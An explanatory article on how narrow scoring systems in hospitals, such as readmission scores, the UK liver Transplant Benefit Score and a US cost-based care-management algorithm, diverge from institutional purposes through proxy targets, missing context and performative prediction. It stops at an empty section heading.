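# Can narrow optimising systems be made aware of their role in health care and society?

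## What does a narrow optimising system know about the institution it works in?

Hospitals run many narrow systems, which are computer systems that each do a single task. One estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another ranks people waiting for a donated liver, and another calculates insulin doses. Many narrow systems are also optimising systems. Their designers chose a quantity, called the objective, and the system, or the procedure that produced it, makes that quantity as large or as small as it can.

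People who do jobs similar to a narrow system's learn much that no job description mentions. A discharge nurse knows who reads the list she writes, which ward is short of staff this week and which patients have nobody at home. A narrow system has only the information its designers gave it and what arrives through its inputs. Doctors and managers still act on its output, so it matters whether designers can supply more, and whether the system could then be called "aware".

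### One score and its parts

A hypothetical hospital wants fewer patients to fall ill again soon after they go home. On the day a patient leaves, the hospital's software uses their age, diagnoses and past admissions to compute a readmission score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. During the following week, nurses phone the patients with the highest scores.

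The designers fit the score to old records. For each past patient *i* they have the inputs *x*ᵢ and an entry *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the patient came back within 30 days and 0 if not. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model *f* to make the average penalty as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log f(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − f(xᵢ)) ]

The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to someone who came back, or a high one to someone who stayed well. L is the objective, and *y*, the recorded variable that the model learns to predict, is the target. The purpose is what the institution wants from the system, in this case people who recover at home, and it does not appear in the formula. Readmission is a proxy for it, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. The proxy is rough because a patient who dies at home in the second week is recorded as a 0. So is a patient who falls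 ill again and goes to a different hospital, if the records cover only the first hospital.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) draw the same line for the EU's AI Act. Objectives are internal to a system and concern its task and results, while the intended purpose is external and takes in the setting and the way people must operate the system. A system fulfils its purpose partly through things outside itself, such as the workflow around it and the instructions for use. (The guidelines are not binding, and they put some uses of logistic regression, a common way to build a score like this one, outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A plain readmission score may therefore escape the Act. It still has an objective and a purpose.)

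People who read the same number can also have different purposes. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex decisions, one participant called death "the appropriate outcome" to predict. Another thought more about how to get patients off pressors, the drugs that maintain blood pressure.

The score's role is its place in the hospital, and L contains no information about it. The role includes the decision the score informs (who gets a call), the nurses who act on it, and the people it affects, including patients who miss a call because someone else ranked higher. It also includes the norms that apply, for instance that nobody should stay in hospital longer because of the score alone.

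### What the score leaves out

Real scores closely resemble the invented one. The LACE index is named after its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits in the previous six months. It runs from 0 to 19, and *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* sets the threshold for high risk at 10. According to *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, the index leaves out social support, cognitive status, depression, nutrition and whether patients take their medicines, and decisions based on it alone may underestimate the risk, especially in older patients.

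Any two patients with the same inputs get the same score, whatever else is true of them. Suppose two 71-year-old men, each with heart failure and two past admissions, leave the hypothetical hospital. One goes to his daughter's house and the other has no home, but both score 0.22.

A system that has no record of patients' housing can miss a large difference in readmission risk. In a British study by Lewer and colleagues (2021), summarised in the review *Predictors and consequences of homelessness in whole-population observational studies*, 61% of homeless patients had an emergency readmission within 12 months, against 33% of housed patients from deprived areas. After adjustment for health at the first admission, the homeless group still had 2.49 times the rate, so a longer list of diagnoses would probably not have explained the gap. A count of past admissions might explain some of it. *Factors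 Associated with Early ED Return Among Patients Discharged After Treatment* found that, among people treated for alcohol withdrawal, 8 of 32 homeless patients entered hospital within 30 days, against 24 of 286 housed ones. This gap is in the same direction, but 32 people are too few to estimate its size reliably.

Context here means any fact about the patient, the workflow, the institution or society that affects whether it is right to act on an output. Housing, for example, is context about the patient.

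At the level of the workflow, the system does not know whether a nurse is free to call the patients it flags. If 100 patients leave in a day and 10 of them will come back, a score that catches 80% of the returners and correctly clears 80% of the others will flag 8 people who need the call and 18 who do not. The nurses may have time to call only 12 of those 26. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that on real wards where only about 10% of patients return, models that do well on the usual accuracy measure set off so many false alarms that clinicians turn the alerts off.

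The score has no input for what the hospital's payers reward. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions after particular conditions. In 2026, the American Hospital Association reported that Medicare was adding readmission after sepsis to this programme, with an extra year before the measure affects payment. When it does, the hospital will have a new reason to telephone its sepsis patients, but their scores will not change. A finance director might argue that they should, and a nurse with a sicker patient further down the list might object.

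The system's inputs reflect social conditions. Where people without insurance put off going to hospital, a short record of past admissions can mean poor access to care rather than good health, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

These four levels are one way to divide the subject. Vandemeulebroucke (2024), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine*, criticises the habit of treating AI systems as isolated objects in a local setting, and uses five levels: individual-relational, organisational, societal, global and historical. His global level includes the energy, water and raw materials that the systems consume.

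Designers who want to add the missing information about the institution may find that health records have no code for it. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 empirical studies of how physicians decide and identified 946 context factors, excluding laboratory values, vital signs and other physiological data about the main diagnosis. A follow-up, *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke, 2026), searched for 189 concepts from that review in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for coding health records. It found a match for 70 of the 75 concepts about patients but for only 7 of the 14 about institutions, which include clinical load, resources and finance. The institutional group is small, and the two reviewers, working separately, agreed on the right match only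 68.8% of the time. The existence of a code also doesn't mean that anyone enters it. Still, a model that learns from health records can learn only from what they contain, which is much more about patients than about hospitals.

### Three things "aware" can mean

A model does indirectly pick up some information about how its institution runs. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022), a chapter for the US National Academy of Medicine, reports that the hour of a laboratory test can predict a patient's outcome better than the result does, because a test at two in the morning implies an emergency. A model may likewise learn that patients whom the chaplain visits are more likely to die, but it contains no information about what a chaplain is for.

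The same chapter warns against the easy assumption that software which can pick out malignant skin lesions in photographs "knows" what skin cancer is and that a surgeon is considering cutting it out. A person who recognised the lesion would understand both, but narrow algorithms "have no such general comprehension". Renaming the classifier's two answers from "malignant" and "benign" to "A" and "B" illustrates this, because its accuracy stays exactly the same.

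So what would it take to call the readmission score aware of its role? The word can mean three quite different things.

Built-in context is context that designers put into the objective, the data or the constraints before anyone uses the system. They might leave planned returns out of the target, or cap the list at 12 names because the nurses can make 12 calls on a normal day. The system doesn't need to understand this context, which could be stored in a spreadsheet.

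The system receives run-time context during use, and this changes its output. For example, the software might read the staff roster each morning and cut the list to the number of calls that the nurses on duty can make.

A system that reasons about its role goes further, using an explicit description of its job (this list determines which patients a nurse phones, and the aim is that people recover at home) to decide what to do in a case nobody specified. If the homeless man has no phone, such a system would infer that a place on the call list would not help him, and would send his name to whoever arranges visits to shelters.

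The approaches differ in how much the designers have to foresee. For the cap of 12, they had to know the number in advance, while for the roster they only had to know that it varies. Reasoning about role is supposed to cope with facts that no designer thought of. This makes it attractive but also hard to test, because nobody can write a complete set of test cases for unforeseen facts.

In all three cases, "aware" means that some fact about the system's place in the hospital affects its output. None of them implies consciousness, and a hospital can settle every question about its call list without knowing whether the system has conscious experience.

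### Why nobody can finish the list

In AI, the difficulty of foreseeing what matters is called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to 1969 work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on machines that reason in logic. A programmer can write one formula for the fact that painting a box changes its colour, and another for the fact that moving it changes its position. These formulas leave open whether moving the box also changes its colour, so the programmer must add that it does not, and also that painting the box does not change its position. M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000. Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem with default rules, which assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence of a change.

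This led philosophers to a wider problem, still open, of how a system works out which facts are relevant to what it is doing. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant fact is that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. Relevance depends on the task and the setting, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any fact could turn out to be relevant, so none can be ruled out in advance.

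A readmission score doesn't have to work out which facts matter, because its designers decided that when they chose its input columns. Their choice stays fixed while the hospital and its surroundings change. A bus route to the clinic might close, or the lift might break in a block where a patient with heart failure lives on the fifth floor. The designers can add a column for each of these facts once somebody has thought of it, but other relevant facts will still be missing. When a missing fact makes a plausible output wrong for the patient, the result is a contextual error. A side effect is a change the system makes to something people care about but its objective leaves out.

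A nurse with a list of calls can notice something that was on no list, such as a patient leaving in January without shoes. She will still miss things, and people also fail to foresee consequences, even when they have all the information. Philosophers set up the puzzle around machines that store facts as sentences, and they disagree about whether it carries over to systems that learn from data. The hospital's version does not depend on that dispute, because the score has a finite set of columns that somebody chose.

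### General models around narrow scores

As recently as December 2024, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) described AI systems as "practically useless if they stray outside their lanes". General-purpose models can now read records, write software and follow a job description, so one might expect them to have replaced the readmission score.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Regression with Nonparametric Estimation and Structured Selection for Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2025) notes that readmission models are often used even though most predict poorly. *Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* uses LACE to describe the risk of patients in nine hospitals of one US health system.

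General models have also done badly at the score's own task, predicting readmission. In *ReMedi* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to reason step by step, flagged 99.2% of the patients who were readmitted and about 97% of those who were not, so it flagged nearly everyone. *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026) gave small general models the scans and records of patients with suspected blood clots in the lung. It measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who was readmitted above one who was not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best AUROC for readmission was 0.56 without worked examples and 0.61 with four.

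Both tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current ones could do. But according to the second paper's explanation, readmission depends on social and institutional factors that a short patient history may not capture. If that is right, a more capable model will not help much until somebody gives it the missing facts.

Hospitals have begun to place general models around the narrow task. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), a team had Claude Opus 4.5 read the records of readmitted patients and look for things the hospital could have done differently. By the fourth version of the prompt, the team was adding examples of factors the hospital could not change, such as patients discharging themselves or missing an appointment that staff had scheduled. A clinician then checked the output for four patients.

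The model could read the notes, but the hospital's staff had to tell it in writing where the hospital's responsibility ended. Their answer was specific to that hospital. A hospital that sends a car for patients who miss appointments would have counted missed appointments among its responsibilities.

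## What happens when the target differs from what the institution wants?

If the readmission score's target differs slightly from what the institution wants, nurses phone some of the wrong people. The same kind of mismatch occurred in two systems that ration scarcer resources. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks adults who need a donated liver. A commercial program in the United States ranked patients for extra help with complicated illnesses by predicting what their care would cost.

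Ratti notes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) that a system's purpose generally lies outside its software. Testing the software's accuracy therefore cannot reveal a gap between the system's target and what the institution wants.

### How the score ranks patients

Until March 2018, a British patient's chance of getting a liver depended partly on where donors died. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in their paper on the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) that each liver used to go first to the transplant centre for the donor's zone, which chose among its own patients by estimated need. Doctors could estimate need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula that uses a few blood tests.

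In November 2013, a working group began looking for a better system. According to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it chose to rank patients by benefit. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit as the difference between a patient's predicted survival with a transplant and without one. Ranking by benefit seems to serve both aims, because patients close to death have a lot to gain from a transplant, while those who would die soon after the operation have little.

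The TBS covers livers from adult donors who are brain-dead. Emergency patients, some children and a few other groups come first. If none of them takes the liver, the software goes through these steps:

1. It picks one of two waiting lists at random. Nine times in ten it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer.
2. It keeps the patients who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor.
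3. It predicts how long each of them would live without a transplant, counting no more than five years.
4. It predicts how long each would live with this particular liver, again counting no more than five years.
5. It subtracts the time without a transplant from the time with one. The answer, in days, is the patient's score.
6. It sorts the patients by score. The top patient's hospital then has 45 minutes to accept the liver, and can accept it only for that patient.

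In symbols, let S_T(t) be the predicted chance that a patient is alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and S_W(t) the chance that the same patient is alive after *t* years without it. Then, in years,

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt

Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to be alive during the next five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826.

BBC News, in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, counted 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor in the calculation, 28 in all. The policy that took effect in October 2025 lists 16 and six. Among them are the patient's age, kidney support, blood sodium and previous abdominal surgery, the number and size of any tumours, and the donor's age, diabetes and cause of death. (The list still has a line for whether the patient is in hospital, although NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight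 of that factor to zero in May 2023.)

The list has no entry for how a patient feels. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a 46-year-old patient describes an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts.) A survival score would presumably rank such a patient low, because the itch makes life miserable but doesn't quickly kill. Patients like this, whose illness doctors call a variant syndrome, go on the second waiting list in step 1, which ranks them by waiting time. From the start of the scheme to September 2025, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, 491 of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage went to the second list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The designers evidently knew that transplants serve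 purposes besides survival, and they provided for those by reserving a tenth of the livers.

### Why the five-year limit matters

About 85% of patients are still alive five years after a liver transplant, so five years is an odd point to stop counting. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' reason: data for five years of follow-up "were readily available", and data for longer periods were not.

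A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate what younger patients gain because the formula would ignore every year of life after the fifth. The group wrote that "younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives" and pointed out that long waits damage careers and families.

A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* quantified this objection. The researchers started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list (a UKELD of at least 49). The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and calculated what the TBS would predict for each age group. The first three rows below give the medians. The last two rows replace the capped survival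 after transplant with hypothetical lifetimes of 12 and 25 years, to show the effect of removing the cap.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |
| *Invented* lifetime after transplant, no limit | 4,383 days (12 years) | 9,131 days (25 years) |
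| Benefit using the invented lifetime | 4,120 days | 8,270 days |

(The median scores differ a little from the result of subtracting the medians above them, because the patient with the median score is usually not the patient with the median survival.)

The older group scores almost twice as high with the limit, but the hypothetical younger patient gains about twice as much as the older one when the limit is removed. Each patient's illness is the same in the third row and the last.

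Nearly all of the older group's lead comes from the predictions of survival without a transplant, where the medians are 598 days apart. The medians for survival after a transplant are 26 days apart, because both groups are close to the maximum of 1,826 days. A 30-year-old who will live to 80 with a new liver can get at most 1,826 days of credit for it, the same as a 68-year-old who will live to 75. Narayanan and colleagues point out that survival after transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, and that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. Yet the main argument for replacing the old system was the wish to take account of survival after transplant.

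The last row of the table overstates the younger patient's benefit, because the 861 days without a transplant also come from a capped prediction, and some younger patients would live past five years without a new liver. But the invented younger patient would still benefit more than the older one unless they could survive nearly 14 years without a transplant.

Extending the limit modestly might make very little difference. Suppose that both invented patients are certain to live their 12 and 25 years. With a ten-year limit, each gets credit for ten years after the transplant, and the older patient is still 598 days ahead. The younger one overtakes only when the limit passes about 13 and a half years. This calculation is crude, since real patients can die at any time, and real survival curves would move the crossing point. Still, it suggests that giving more weight to years of life beyond the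 fifth, as the seven patient groups ask NHS Blood and Transplant to do, would require quite distant forecasts. To predict survival 20 years after a transplant, statisticians need patients who had their operations at least 20 years ago, with the surgery and drugs of the time. The designers dealt with this real difficulty by giving every year after the fifth a value of zero, but that is also a forecast of a sort, and a worse one than most doctors would make by guessing.

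The time limit may not be the only problem. In the Edinburgh study, the older and younger groups had identical median scores on three standard measures of liver disease: UKELD, where both medians were 56, and the two measures that Eurotransplant and the United States use. But the TBS predicted that the older group would survive less than a third as long without a transplant. Some of this difference is surely real, because age makes people more likely to die of a given illness and the standard measures leave it out. However, the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. If so, a longer time limit would not correct that inaccuracy.

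In the model, some patients aged 60 and over scored high enough that they would probably get a liver even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. To score as high, many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The study's figures suggest that he slightly overstated this, because many of them could, but only when they were in far more danger than the older patients ahead of them.

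### Fewer deaths on the list, or more years of life

Younger patients waited longer even before 2018. According to BBC News, people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60. Some years into the new scheme the gap was 156 days. (The "four times" in the headline fits the growth of the gap, rather than the length of the wait.)

Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the system to the BBC by saying that the service must stop people dying on the waiting list. Raj and colleagues make a similar defence in a letter to *The Lancet*, arguing that deaths on the list fell after the TBS was introduced, according to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues. The Edinburgh researchers accept this and add that death rates had become equal across ages, so the older patients who moved up the list had previously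 been dying at a higher rate than the younger ones.

The early evidence supports Raj and colleagues. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report preliminary evidence that deaths on the transplant waiting list fell while survival after transplant stayed about the same, which they consider a net benefit.

The improvement is harder to see over a longer period. In the ninety-month review, from October 2025, between 6% and 12% of patients since 2018 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the range was 10% to 11%. Within two years of joining, it was 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

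It is difficult to know how much of any improvement came from the score, because nobody ran the old and new formulas side by side. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one on the day it introduced the score. A national list would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors even under the old formula, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the change of lists explains part of the fall in deaths. The pandemic then disrupted liver offers and hospital work.

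Centres can also bypass the score, which makes the harm to younger patients harder to measure. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a hospital rather than to a named patient, and its doctors can choose who gets them. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft findings of an official review, calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members because doctors can give them to patients whom the TBS ranks low. Such a liver is about twice as likely to fail. If a younger patient gets one after a long wait, it is counted as a transplant in the statistics, and the harm from the low score appears only as the extra risk of failure.

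Whether the ranking is a mistake depends on which part of the 2013 instructions matters more. Putting the patients who will die soonest at the top, many of whom are old, is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deaths on the list this year, but badly wrong if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible from donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a page that introduces the scheme to hospital staff, promises both more years of life gained and fewer deaths on the list. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group would put another at a disadvantage. He is right, but the choice of five years also put one group at a disadvantage, and nobody presented it to the public as a choice between age groups.

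On either view the score is an awkward fit. If the purpose is to save the people in most immediate danger, the prediction of survival after transplant adds complexity and barely changes the order. If it is to gain years of life, the limit throws away most of the information that would be needed. The public does not seem to object to medical prediction as such. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 UK adults, 91.9% of those in the relevant half of the sample found it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of a medical prediction that had nothing to do with behaviour. The question is what to predict. (Narayanan and colleagues make the further charge that predictive ranking brings in a utilitarian ethics without a public decision to adopt one.)

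### A mistake that better fitting could correct

The score also disadvantaged people with liver cancer, for a different reason. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. When researchers added cancer to a hypothetical patient's record and changed nothing else, the predicted survival without a transplant went up. No doctor would believe this result, but nobody could spot the problem by reading either model alone, because it appeared only when someone compared the two models' outputs.

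In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during COVID-19, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the TBS. According to a summary of the letter by Raj and colleagues, they partly defend this on the grounds that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that an early transplant often turns out badly because the cancer returns. That could justify ranking some cancer patients low, but not using a formula that predicts that the same person would live longer if they had cancer.

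NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind both halves of the score on 4 October 2022. In April 2025 PSC Support and the other patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

The cancer problem was an inaccurate prediction of the right quantity. Statisticians could look for it by comparing predicted survival with actual survival, and could correct it with new data without redefining the score. They could not have corrected the age problem that way. The 2022 update kept the five-year limit, so even with perfect predictions, the revised score would count only five years for a patient with 40 years left to live.

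Narayanan and colleagues think the age problem lasted partly because of how people usually examine algorithms. NHS Blood and Transplant's public material prominently lists the patient and donor variables, and critics tend to look for unfairness there. The target gets much less attention. In a 2024 paper, the developers discussed the five-year limit as one of the score's weaknesses but did not mention that it ranks younger patients lower.

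### The review of 2025

About 70% of people who join the list for a planned liver transplant get one within two years. NHS Blood and Transplant had 781 people on the UK liver list at the end of March 2025. By then a formal review of the scheme was under way, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) was collecting patients' views for it.

The review committee's draft accepted much of what the critics wanted. According to PSC Support's response of 29 September, recommendation 3.1 was that a revised scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable". The committee also wanted a need-based score that combined UKELD with quality of life and other clinical measures, extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, and an appeals process. PSC Support backed nearly all of this. It was less confident about the timetable, because the Liver Advisory Group, the committee in charge of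 the rules, had agreed to some changes more than five years earlier that had still not been made.

The new scheme has been slow to arrive. The allocation policy that came into force four days after PSC Support's response still uses the TBS, with age first in its list of patient characteristics. In November the statisticians told the Liver Advisory Group in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* that they were examining what effect the recommendations would have. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Edinburgh study, would lead the implementation, but gave no date for a change in how the score treats age.

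A score based on need would abandon the idea of benefit that the working group chose in 2014. In one sense this would be a smaller change than it sounds, because survival after transplant contributes little to the present ranking. The target would at least match what the score already does. The score would not count the decades that a younger patient stands to gain, unless the committee accounts for them elsewhere, such as in the extra points.

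Removing age from the variables while keeping the five-year target would be a weaker remedy. Any variable correlated with age, such as the type of liver disease, could have part of the same effect. Narayanan and colleagues also dislike this approach, because removing sensitive facts from a model usually fails to make it fairer and can make it less fair. They prefer better data, or a rule that keeps the ages of recipients close to a mix that society has agreed on, though they concede that leaving out age is easier to defend to non-experts. The American program shows that a model can treat two groups very differently without any input that separates them.

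### Health costs in place of health need

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, in which nurses give extra attention to people with complicated illnesses. The programmes have too few places for everyone who might benefit, so hospitals buy software to choose patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used commercial algorithm had given to patients, along with the patients' medical records. Narayanan and colleagues call their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a classic on the harm that a wrong target can do.

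The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total health costs for the next. It did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the care-management programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

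Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The two groups had similar costs the following year, so the program was doing its task about equally well for both. But Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same offer of help. At the score that led to automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

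This happened because cost depends on more than illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the hospital system spent about $1,800 less per year on those who were Black. Patients generate fewer bills when they cannot take time off work, have no transport to a clinic, have good reason to distrust doctors, or have doctors who order fewer tests. The program correctly predicted that these patients would cost less, but the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of how much help they needed.

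In the first of two further calculations, the researchers gave the places of healthier White patients above the automatic threshold to sicker Black patients below it, until the people at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the ranking was from one based on illness, as measured by the number of chronic conditions.

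In the other calculation, the researchers trained new models on the same patients with the same inputs and changed only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. No one has tested the liver score by changing only the target and keeping the data and method the same.

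A count of active conditions gives mild asthma and advanced heart failure equal weight, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. But it is still much closer to what a care-management nurse is meant to deal with than the size of last year's bill is.

The company that made the program repeated the analysis on a national sample of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions between them than the White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The experiment was run on records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a changed version or whether their patients were better off.

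Two New York State agencies responded quickly to the paper. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, and asked it either to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that bans hospitals and insurers from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. They must make reasonable efforts to find tools that take race, sex, age and certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Race was never an input to the cost program, so this search would not have revealed the racial gap. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital would have to find the gap some other way.

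### What a more accurate model would have done

The cost program met its stated target. The TBS also does what its definition requires, apart from its errors over cancer and any bias that remains in its waiting-list data. In both cases the serious mistake came earlier, when designers chose a target that they had the records to predict. Insurers already had every patient's costs, and the transplant registry had good data for five years.

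More accurate predictions would not have helped much. A perfect forecast of spending would reproduce the gap in spending between Black and White patients. A perfect forecast of five-year survival would still not distinguish a recipient who lives six more years from one who lives 50. The usual way to check either system is to compare its predictions with actual spending or survival. A hospital that did this could get an excellent result while the harm continued.

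A comparison with the number of illnesses patients had, which was outside the cost program's target, exposed the program's flaw. The liver score's flaw could be seen from a description of the proposed formula. When a patient group objected in 2015, the scheme had not started, so there were no results to examine. The group noticed that the formula stopped counting survival after a certain point, and considered which patients would still be alive then.

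## What happens when a prediction changes the care it predicts?

Hospital records show what happened to patients after somebody decided how to treat them. A model fitted to those records learns the effects of the treatment along with the effects of the illness, and no label in the data separates the two. This is a problem even when the model predicts exactly what the institution cares about, such as survival.

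In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients, because a cruder method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

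The rule matched the records. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. But the project's predictions were meant to help decide whom to admit to hospital. A model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk could have led doctors to send these patients home without the intensive care that had been keeping them alive.

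The team could have fixed the asthma problem by leaving asthma patients out of the training data or deleting the asthma column (although a column for wheezing might have carried some of the same signal). The logistic regression model had learned the pattern too, but correcting it only required changing one weight. The team worried about what else the neural networks had learned, because nobody could read them. They might, for example, have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

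Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since people with these conditions may get earlier care and more of it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old networks had probably learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody had noticed because the rule-based method happened to produce no rules about them.

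Whether such a model is wrong depends on who uses it. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how asthma patients will fare with their usual care, but a hospital that is about to change that care needs to know how they would fare without it.

Missing data can also reflect the care patients received. Most of the pneumonia patients had no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, and the model gave them a lower risk, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. If a hospital ran the model before doctors had seen any patients, nobody would have a test result, and the model would lower its risk estimate for all of them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking before deployment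 whether the conditions that make a model accurate still hold when it is most needed.

### Data that depend on the model

The asthma pattern in the records came from doctors' decisions. Once a hospital acts on a model, the model's output also shapes the records. A prediction is called performative when it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself inaccurate.

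Standard machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, D, and looks for the model parameters θ with the smallest average penalty on it. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the deployed model, so D becomes D(θ). The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Here *z* is one patient's record, with inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that record. The parameters appear twice, so there are two ways to reduce the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which is predicting the existing patients better, and steering, which is changing what happens to patients in ways that make them easier to predict.

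Acting on a prediction can make it wrong (self-defeating) or make it come true (self-fulfilling). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospital models. A readmission prediction is self-defeating when a high score prompts a follow-up that keeps the patient at home. A high mortality score can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies.

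Predictions are often meant to be self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate in order to help them. Such predictions can still cause problems when the model is updated. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain heart condition return to hospital if a nurse doesn't call them, and 15% return if a nurse does. A readmission model refitted after a year of calls will estimate their risk at 15%, and these patients will drop off the call list. Their readmission rate will then return to 30%.

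### Twenty more deaths and a better AUROC

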